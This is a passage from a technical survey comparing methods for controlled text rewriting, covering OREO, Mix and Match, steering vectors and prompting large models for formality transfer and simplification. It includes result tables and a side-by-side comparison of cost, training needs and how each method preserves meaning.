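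Revising about 20 tokens took 3 seconds, several times as long as OREO needs. Each proposal requires computing a new energy by masking each of the 20 tokens in turn. One pass over the sentence therefore takes about 400 runs of BERT, and 8 to 15 passes take 3,200 to 6,000, although a graphics card can do many of these in parallel.

### Asking a large model for a rewrite

In prompting, the user gives a large left-to-right model the source text and an instruction, and the model writes a new version. This needs no classifier, energy function or gradient. The model can read every original word while it writes, but it generates every word again, so any of them may change.

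Yu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial model, rewrite 200 informal sentences as formal and 200 formal sentences as informal. They used GPT-4o to judge the results by their own strict definition of formality, the one they had built their 3LF dataset to fit.

| Method | F1, to formal | F1, to informal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
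| Instruction and four GYAFC examples | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Instruction and four 3LF examples | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuning on 3LF | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The plain instruction made text formal more reliably than its F1 of 0.66 suggests, because F1 also penalises formal outputs that should have been informal. The F1 and accuracy together imply that the model wrote formally about nine times in ten, whether or not it was supposed to. A user who only wants formal text would therefore have done better with the instruction than with the model fine-tuned on 3LF, which succeeded in 81% of cases. Adding GYAFC examples made the outputs less formal, which fits the finding that most of that corpus's "formal" sentences are actually casual.

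Three annotators also judged whether successful rewrites kept the meaning, but only for fine-tuned models. GPT-4.1-nano kept it in 81% of them after training on GYAFC and in 85% after training on 3LF. In one failure, it rewrote "good god how old are you" as "One may wonder about the age of the individual in question", which loses the speaker's surprise and no longer addresses anyone. In a separate test with GPT-4o, the sentiment of the text shifted in 14% to 25% of formality rewrites, depending on the type of text, with the highest rate for chat and social media.

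For simplification, model size matters a great deal. *Simplify-This* (Cohen, Bul and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning in nine models of 139 to 783 million parameters, using ten prompt designs and 124,000 pairs of complex and simple sentences for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models generally had higher SARI scores. Prompting often scored higher on measures that reward similarity to the source, but in many of these cases more than half of the outputs were exact copies. Thirteen people made 260 comparisons and preferred the fine-tuned outputs overall, even though copies had been removed. OREO's RoBERTa is about as large as the smallest of these models, so prompting a model of that size is unlikely to replace OREO. However, only two of the nine models had been trained to follow instructions, which put prompting at a disadvantage.

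Larger models do much better. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2025 human evaluation by Wu and Arase in which GPT-4 made fewer errors than earlier fine-tuned systems, although it still had some trouble replacing words and preserving content. They also cite evidence that prompted models can make a text easier or harder but often miss a precise grade level.

Results also vary between attempts with the same model. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) describes a system that generates several simplifications of a scientific text for this reason. A second task in the same competition was to detect unwanted additions, including content with no basis in the source and instructions leaked from the prompt. Such errors tend to spread through a document.

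A simplified text can be easy to read but incorrect. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from other sciences compared computer-science summaries with GPT-4o-mini's simplified versions, giving 92 judgments each on understanding, naturalness and simplicity. These criteria don't cover factual accuracy, which readers from outside the field would struggle to judge. Annotators can judge fairly consistently whether a simplification preserves meaning if they are asked to check it against the original. *Document-Level Text Simplification in Estonian Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports an agreement of κ = 0.73 on meaning for the outputs of Gemini 2.0, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3, compared with 0.67 on grammar and on simplicity (1 is perfect agreement).

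The models in these evaluations are small or no longer recent, so the strongest models of late 2026 probably make fewer errors.

### The methods side by side

The times below come from different hardware and tasks, so only large differences mean much.

| Method | What changes | Training | Access to the model | Cost per sentence | What holds the meaning in place | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
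| OREO | Hidden states, then one span per round | Masked model and attribute head, on unpaired text | Weights and gradients | 0.12 s per round | Copied words and stored states | At the threshold δ or after 4 rounds |
| MASKER | One span | Masked model, on unpaired text in both styles | Output probabilities | 4.18 s | Copied words | After one edit |
| Search over a latent vector | One vector for the whole text | Autoencoder and classifiers | Weights and gradients | Several gradient steps, one decoding | A short move or a content predictor | At a target score or a step limit |
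| PPLM | Stored keys and values | Small classifier, or only a word list | Weights and gradients | 16 to 25 s for 20 tokens | Nothing, as there is no source | When the text ends |
| Gradient steering of BART | Decoder's hidden states | Attribute classifier | Weights and gradients | About 100 gradient steps | Source in the encoder, KL penalty | When the text ends |
| Steering vectors | Hidden states at chosen layers | None for simple vectors, but labelled examples | Hidden states | One addition per token and layer | Source in the prompt, if there is one | When the text ends |
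| Steered diffusion models | Hidden states at every step | Vector or sparse autoencoder | Hidden states | 30 to 1,024 steps | Unmasked words, when editing | When no masks remain |
| FUDGE, GeDi, DExperts | Next-word probabilities | Classifier or small language models | Output probabilities | 0.2 to 0.4 s for 20 tokens | Source in the base model, if there is one | When the text ends |
| Mix and Match | One token at a time | Attribute classifier | Output scores | 3 s | Two energy terms, start from the source | After 8 to 15 passes |
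| Prompting | The instruction | None | Text in, text out | One answer from a large model | Source in the prompt | When the text ends |

Gradient steering of a small masked model makes most sense when a text needs a few changes of wording and everything else has to stay the same. OREO copies every word outside the span it rewrites, so a date or a figure there can't change, while a prompted model has to reproduce it correctly. A user can see the span before the model refills it and can reject it or choose another. Training uses unpaired sentences and takes a few hours on one graphics card. The model is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so private text doesn't have to go to an outside service. Mix and Match shares most of these advantages and checks each version against the source, but it is slower and can't change the text's length.

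Steering a small model helps little when a sentence needs rebuilding. Yu and colleagues give the example of "unless it's with the wrong man", which needs a main clause added to make it formal. OREO's short edits can't do this well, and they can't split a long sentence into two properly restructured ones. A large model can do both from a single instruction, and targeting a different attribute takes a new instruction rather than more fine-tuning. A large model is probably also the better choice when the words that need replacing carry important facts, because those words stay in its input while it generates the new text.
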